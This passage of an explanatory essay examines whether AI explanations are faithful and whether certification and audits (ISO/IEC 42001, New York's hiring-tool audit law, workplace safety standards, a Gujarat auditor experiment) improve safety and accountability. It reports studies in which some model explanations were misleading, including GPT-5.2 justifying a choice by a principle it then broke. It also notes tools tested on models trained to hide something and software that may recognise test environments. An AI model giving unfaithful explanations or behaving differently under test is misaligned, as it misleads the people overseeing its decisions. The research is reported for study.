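Incomplete explanations can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a test close to behavioural accuracy. They gave 18 models short profiles of people and asked for a decision and an explanation, for example on whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. Five other models then predicted the decision on a similar profile, with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated

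gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which has the same form as the 60 per cent calculation for the lender's rule. If accuracy rose from 70 to 80 per cent, for instance, the gain would be 10/30, or 33 per cent.

Over 7,000 pairs of profiles, every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain information about how it decides.

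However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next decision wrong after reading them. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It did not swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. In a task on predicting income, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did, which suggests that such cases do not come mainly from hiding social bias.

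Assessors who can run the system can test its behaviour directly instead of relying on predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated investigator that edits a prompt, reruns the model 30 times and measures how often its behaviour changes. In one case, a model misdescribed some code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator replaced the parameter names "max" and "min" with "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts, which is strong evidence that the original names had caused the error.

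The same study tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of them helped another AI agent predict which edits would matter, although all three had succeeded in earlier tests on models trained to hide something. The tools' output usually included both the factor and the behaviour but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. An assessor who received a report from such a tool would still have to run the experiment. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, so checking 500 explanations this way would cost at most about $1,000.

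### Whether people catch more errors

Accurate explanations are of little use if people misread them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human participants predicted a language model's answers more accurately when they saw its explanations. Without explanations, they tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced that tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong. Participants also became more confident, which helps only when their predictions are right.

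People can predict what a system will do without noticing that it has made a mistake. A loan officer who knows that the software counts a missing address history as zero years can predict the resulting refusal. To catch the error, the officer must also realise that the applicant has an address history and the file is incomplete. Models that were supposed to be interpretable could even leave people less able to detect and correct errors, according to Krishna and colleagues' summary of an older experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others.

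A trial like the one suggested earlier for automation bias, with 20 wrong recommendations among 100 applications, could measure this. Both groups of officers would see the recommendations, but only one group would see explanations. The figures below are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
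| Correct decisions overall | 80 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise that explanations improved decisions, even though the officers would have missed 50% more errors. If the purpose of human oversight is to catch errors, the second row matters most, and a standard that required only overall accuracy would hide it.

### The limits named in Annex C

TS 6254 addresses the risk that explanations could mislead people. Its Annex C covers "concerns and limitations", and the annex's headings in the March 2025 ISO/IEC draft include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. ISO marks the annex as informative in the published text, so suppliers do not have to act on it.

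*Confirmation bias* could lead an officer who already distrusts an applicant to take "two missed payments" as proof without checking whether the payments were really missed. An accurate explanation makes this mistake easier because it gives the officer a reason that fits what they already believe.

*Over-interpretation* means reading more into an explanation than it contains. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) describes this as inferring "spurious information" and argues that research has neglected the problem while concentrating on making explanations clearer. For example, Ines might see that her income contributed 0 points compared with the average and wrongly conclude that earning more would not help, when another €20,000 a year would have got her the loan.

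*Excessive persuasion* is a particular risk with language models, which can write a fluent defence of almost any decision. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures sounds convincing, but the second case contradicts it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that poor explanations can lead to wrong decisions and manipulation, so giving an explanation is not necessarily safer than giving none.

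Adding more detail, the obvious remedy for the other three, can cause *information overload*. A letter that listed every comparison, caveat and exception might be completely accurate and go unread.

### What a conformity test could detect

Assessors could detect some of these failures with tests that already exist, though each test has a gap.

| Failure | Possible test | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
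| The explanation names a factor that had no influence | Change only that factor and run the system again | Factors that matter only in combination, or that another factor replaces |
| The explanation omits an influence | Plant a known influence, such as a manager's note, and see whether the explanation mentions it | Influences the tester did not think of |
| The software behaves differently under test | Rerun real applications from the logs and compare the scores | Software that recognises the test environment |
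| Officers accept wrong recommendations | Run a controlled trial that includes known errors | Habits that develop over months of use |
| Applicants read too much into a letter | Ask them what would change the decision, then check their answers against the model | Applicants unlike those in the trial |

The first test would catch the statement that Ines's savings were too low, because changing her savings would never change her score. Confirmation bias is harder to detect because it depends on what an officer already believes. A tester could give two groups of officers the same file and explanation, but also show one group an unfavourable, irrelevant remark about the applicant. If that group overlooked more errors, the remark would be the likely reason.

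A standard that required such tests would have to set the measure, the cases and the pass mark in advance, so that a supplier could not try both sufficiency and comprehensiveness and report only the better result. A certificate could then include a claim that a buyer could check, such as "for 95 of 100 randomly chosen refusals, correcting the factor named in the letter changed the decision".

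## Whether certification improves safety or accountability

Certified products could be better on average even if no company changed anything to get its certificate. Companies that already test their products carefully find an audit easier to pass, so they have more reason to volunteer for one. Because of this *selection effect*, a lender that switches to certified software and receives fewer complaints could be wrong to credit the certificate.

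If selection means that careful suppliers seek certificates and careless ones don't, a certificate is still a useful signal to a buyer who only wants to know which of two suppliers is safer. A government considering compulsory certification faces the harder question of whether careless suppliers would improve if they had to be certified.

Accountability, as distinct from safety, concerns who can demand an answer from a company and what happens if the answer is bad or never comes. Certification could reduce wrongful loan refusals without giving Ines any way to contest hers, or it could give her a complaints procedure without making wrongful refusals less common.

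### Telling selection from effect

*Enhancing OSH Performance* examines ISO 45001, a management standard for health and safety at work. It combines data on 100 organisations with a survey of 151 people, and finds that certified organisations had fewer injuries and deaths than uncertified ones. This difference could also arise if safer organisations were more likely to apply for certification.

Researchers can do better by combining two techniques. With *matching*, they compare each certified company with uncertified ones that looked similar before certification. They often match on a propensity score, the estimated probability that a company with a given size, industry and history would seek certification. With *difference-in-differences*, they compare how much each group changed over time. The figures below are invented.

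| Upheld complaints per 10,000 loan decisions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders that became certified | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| Similar lenders that did not | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| All uncertified lenders | 80 | 75 | −5 |

A plain comparison afterwards, 38 against 75, suggests that certification halves complaints. But the certified lenders started at 50, and similar lenders improved by 5 without a certificate. The estimated effect is

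(38 − 50) − (45 − 50) = −7

which is about 16 per cent below the 45 complaints one would have expected.

Even this estimate could be wrong. Suppose a lender appoints a new head of risk who applies for certification and also rewrites the lending rules. Matching accounts only for characteristics recorded beforehand, so it would attribute the improvement from the new rules to certification. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides which companies are certified, so ambitious managers end up in both groups.

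### The missing studies of AI certificates

No published study appears to have applied any of these designs to ISO/IEC 42001 or to IEEE's CertifAIEd mark, partly because accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024–2025. A before-and-after study needs records from both periods, and few companies have been certified for long. Evidence on the standard's adoption also "remains thin", according to *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language model applications.

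Companies' own accounts are easier to find. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK mapped the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 onto its existing information security system and chose metrics for monitoring its AI assistant. Other companies could learn from this account, but it has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the assistant makes fewer mistakes as a result. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed method for scoring AI risks, cites research by Biroğul as showing that adopting the standard can improve governance practices. Better practices may well lead to fewer failures, but researchers would need to count failures to confirm this.

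An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides no assurance about any particular system, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also warns. For physical systems that contain AI, *CEDAR-42001* (2026) therefore proposes adding a separate diagnosis of the system to the audit. It applies the method retrospectively to an October 2023 accident involving a Cruise robotaxi. Because the accident happened about two months before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, it does not test whether certified companies have fewer accidents.

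Certifiers describe the benefits more confidently. BSI, which sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, tells customers that the standard demonstrates "that decisions can be traced and explained". As the example of Mara's vendor showed, this is true only of companies that have set that objective and met it.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has come closer than anywhere else to a public test of AI audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on 5 July 2023, employers may not use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. Unlike voluntary certification, the audit is compulsory and examines a tool's results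 instead of a company's processes. But the employer still hires an outside auditor and publishes a document, much as it would with a certificate.

The document's main figure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which they treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The New York law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

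Few employers published anything at first. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the 95 per cent of employers for which the students found no audit report broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of staff, so two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit.

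Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit might reflect a violation, an exemption or an employer with no such software. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. That is a change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the people who replaced the software were fairer.

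### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants and 16 per cent used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. One audit that used test data relied on scores from a random number generator, which would make almost any tool look fair.

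About 53 per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This does not necessarily contradict Wright and colleagues, who found only nine such ratios among 386, because they counted individual ratios rather than audits. An audit has separate ratios for each sex, each ethnic group and many combinations, and one ratio below 0.8 is enough to put the audit among the 53 per cent.

A good ratio can also be misleading, for at least three reasons. The examples in the table are invented.

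| Problem | Published ratio for women | What the ratio could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cut-off | 0.92 | 0.38 among applicants actually shortlisted |
| Missing data | 0.90 | Anything from 0.60 to 1.27 |
| Pooled jobs | 1.00 | 0.60 for one of the jobs |

The *cut-off* problem affects tools that give scores. For these tools, the law's measure is the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers may shortlist far fewer people. Suppose that 1,200 men and 800 women apply to Mara's retailer. If 620 men and 380 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.475 / 0.517 = 0.92. If the retailer shortlists the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the ratio is 0.025 / 0.067 = 0.38.

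*Missing data* affected 83 per cent of the audits, because applicants often do not state their sex or ethnicity. Suppose that a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 / 150 = 0.30, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

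Pooling results across jobs can hide discrimination in opposite directions. A tool might select 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. Men and women would then have the same combined selection rate of 40%, even though the tool disadvantages women for warehouse jobs and men for office jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not address how overall ratios can differ from the ratios for each position.

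A fairness audit of Barcelona's public employment agency found disparities at individual stages of hiring that the overall figures did not show. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that women made up 51.5 per cent of the people registered and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference too small to be statistically significant. When the researchers examined each stage separately, they found impact ratios of 0.76 for shortlisting to full-time jobs and 0.79 for shortlisting to jobs with mid-range salaries. They argue that the system would have passed a New York-style audit.

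The New York rules leave much to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. A standard for such audits could close most of these gaps by setting the cut-off, the treatment of missing data and the level of pooling in advance.

### Who had to answer for the results

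A rejected applicant like Mara could read the audit, if she found it, and complain to the city, but the law gives her no right to sue. Employers must tell candidates about the tool, but Wright and colleagues explain that employers do not have to offer another selection process unless a different law requires one, so her only certain way to avoid the software would be not to apply.

Publishing an honest audit can even be riskier for an employer than illegally withholding it. The penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If employers mostly withhold the bad results, the published ratios will make the tools in use look fairer than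 they are.

Enforcement was weak for at least the first two years. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told the city council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to address this, and had not received many complaints. The number may have been small because some complaints did not get through. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in the State Comptroller's audit that December, three-quarters of test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents.

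The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to review their automated hiring tools, among other products. A more active regulator might change employers' behaviour, but the results so far show that a duty to publish audits does little by itself. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

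### Certificates and injuries at work

Workplace safety offers better evidence, because certificates have existed there for decades and employers record injuries. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with a matched group that did not. The two groups totaled nearly 1,000 companies. In an average year of their matching data, about six in every 1,000 companies adopted the standard, so they had many non-adopters to choose from.

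Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not, according to the working-paper version. This is a weak result for safety. ISO 9001 does not aim to prevent injuries, but *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* (2017) argues that programmes focused on a company's internal practices can have benefits beyond their stated purpose. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 also work through internal practices, so they might affect applicants in a similarly indirect way.

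A standard aimed at safety seems to do more. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. They then used matching and difference-in-differences to estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20 per cent, and cases serious enough to restrict someone's work or move them to another job by 24 per cent.

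The evidence on OHSAS 18001 is probably the most encouraging for AI management standards. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 requires a company to have certain processes. It does not set a maximum number of accidents. The injury data also came from a government agency, not from the certifiers. However, even with matching, improvements made by a new manager could be mistaken for effects of the certificate.

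Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found gains in safety, sales growth, productivity and profits among 211 certified US manufacturers. Their event study measured "abnormal" performance, the difference between a company's actual results and those expected without certification. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, so that a fault in one part quickly affects others. Some AI products fit that description, such as an agent that reads email and makes payments, but applying a result about factories to them would be a stretch without a separate study.

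### The Gujarat experiment

In all these markets, the company usually chooses and pays its own auditor. An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the company does neither. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private firm to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with that regulator for two years and randomly put 233 of 473 factories under new rules, leaving the other 240 under the old ones (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

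The reform changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than an audit was likely to cost.
- Independent engineers repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically within about ten days.
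- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Auditors' reports under the old system were mostly false. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, whereas the engineers found that 59 per cent did. For most factories, auditors reported readings just below the limit, which would show compliance without attracting attention.

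| Factories reported just below the limit for particles | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the share of readings reported as compliant was 29 percentage points higher for auditors under the old rules than for the engineers. The reform cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time, and comparing each firm's reports under the two systems gave similar results, so better auditors don't explain the change. The same auditors reported more honestly when their income no longer depended on pleasing the factory.

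About six months after the last audits, emissions in the reformed group were 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between factories). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for those far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

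Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for instance, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. According to 3ie, which funds such evaluations, the Gujarat regulator began changing its rules in response to the findings to make audits independent.

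### What carries over to AI

Of the problems with Gujarat's audits, the conflict of interest applies most directly to AI certification. Mara's vendor chooses and pays the certifier of its management system, and can switch to another next time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 stops the certifier from also acting as the vendor's consultant, but Gujarat had safeguards too. Auditors there needed qualifications and recertification every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting. Nobody has shown that AI auditors behave as badly, but Gerchick and colleagues found no published failure from a New York auditor that gave tools a "pass" on various criteria, which is a warning sign. Under the AI Act, the supplier of Ines's credit-scoring software can assess itself, so it does not need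 to find a lenient auditor.

Only some findings in an AI audit are *measurable outcomes*. The engineers could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney. A second assessor could likewise recalculate an impact ratio, but could not recheck a finding about "appropriate information" in the same way, because the term is too vague. The standards would have to specify measures and test cases before repeat checks could expose an auditor who assessed explanations carelessly.

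AI products change faster than most factories do, so an accurate audit in January may describe software that nobody uses by June. However, an assessor can store a copy of the model and its test data more easily than a sample of smoke, and a colleague can rerun the whole audit a year later. Repeat checks on a stored model could therefore be cheaper and more exact than those in Gujarat, provided the vendor does not control which version the assessor gets.

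The last condition is a *regulator that acts*. Factories cleaned up because accurate reports could lead to penalties. In New York, a low impact ratio does not violate the audit law, and as of 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under it. Independent auditors would make the published ratios more believable, but employers would still have little reason to improve the ratios unless applicants, buyers or other regulators used them.

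A trial for AI is possible in principle. A government could offer free certification to more suppliers than it can afford to fund, choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. Rare accidents would be a poor outcome to measure. Suppose that 10 per cent of suppliers have a serious incident each year and certification reduces this by a fifth, to 8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about

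2.8² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

suppliers in each group. It would be more practical to give every supplier's product the same set of planted errors, such as applications with a missing address history, and count how many the product or its users catch.

### Whether voluntary certification is worth having

The strongest argument for certification is that process standards have probably worked elsewhere. A 20 per cent fall in injuries is substantial for a standard that sets no limit on injuries. The mechanism is plausible, since people who have to write down risks, assign responsibility for them and investigate failures will sometimes fix a problem they would otherwise have ignored. Voluntary schemes also let assessors make their early mistakes before the law depends on their assessments.

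Certification can help buyers even if it does not improve suppliers, as long as better suppliers are the ones that apply. But if large customers start to demand certificates, careless suppliers will get them too, and certification will become a weaker sign of quality. AI suppliers with something to hide could also be the most eager to get certified, which could make certified suppliers worse on average than uncertified ones. The workplace studies cannot settle whether better or worse AI suppliers apply, because they cover other industries and standards.

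The main argument against certification is that people may rely on it too much. A lender that sees a certificate may skip its own tests, and a legislature may treat an active certification market as a reason to leave applicants without rights. Both would be mistakes on the present evidence, since no study has shown that certified AI suppliers cause less harm. Certification also shifts the power to demand answers to auditors and buyers. A supplier could satisfy every auditor and still owe an applicant like Ines nothing beyond what the law requires.

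A supplier can therefore reasonably seek certification to improve its own work, and a buyer can reasonably count it slightly in the supplier's favour. But a buyer would be unwise to accept it in place of test results or a right to challenge decisions. Buyers could also copy much of the Gujarat reform without waiting for a new law. For example, ten lenders could pay into a common fund that assigns assessors to their software suppliers at random, repeats one assessment in five, and pays more to assessors whose results are confirmed.
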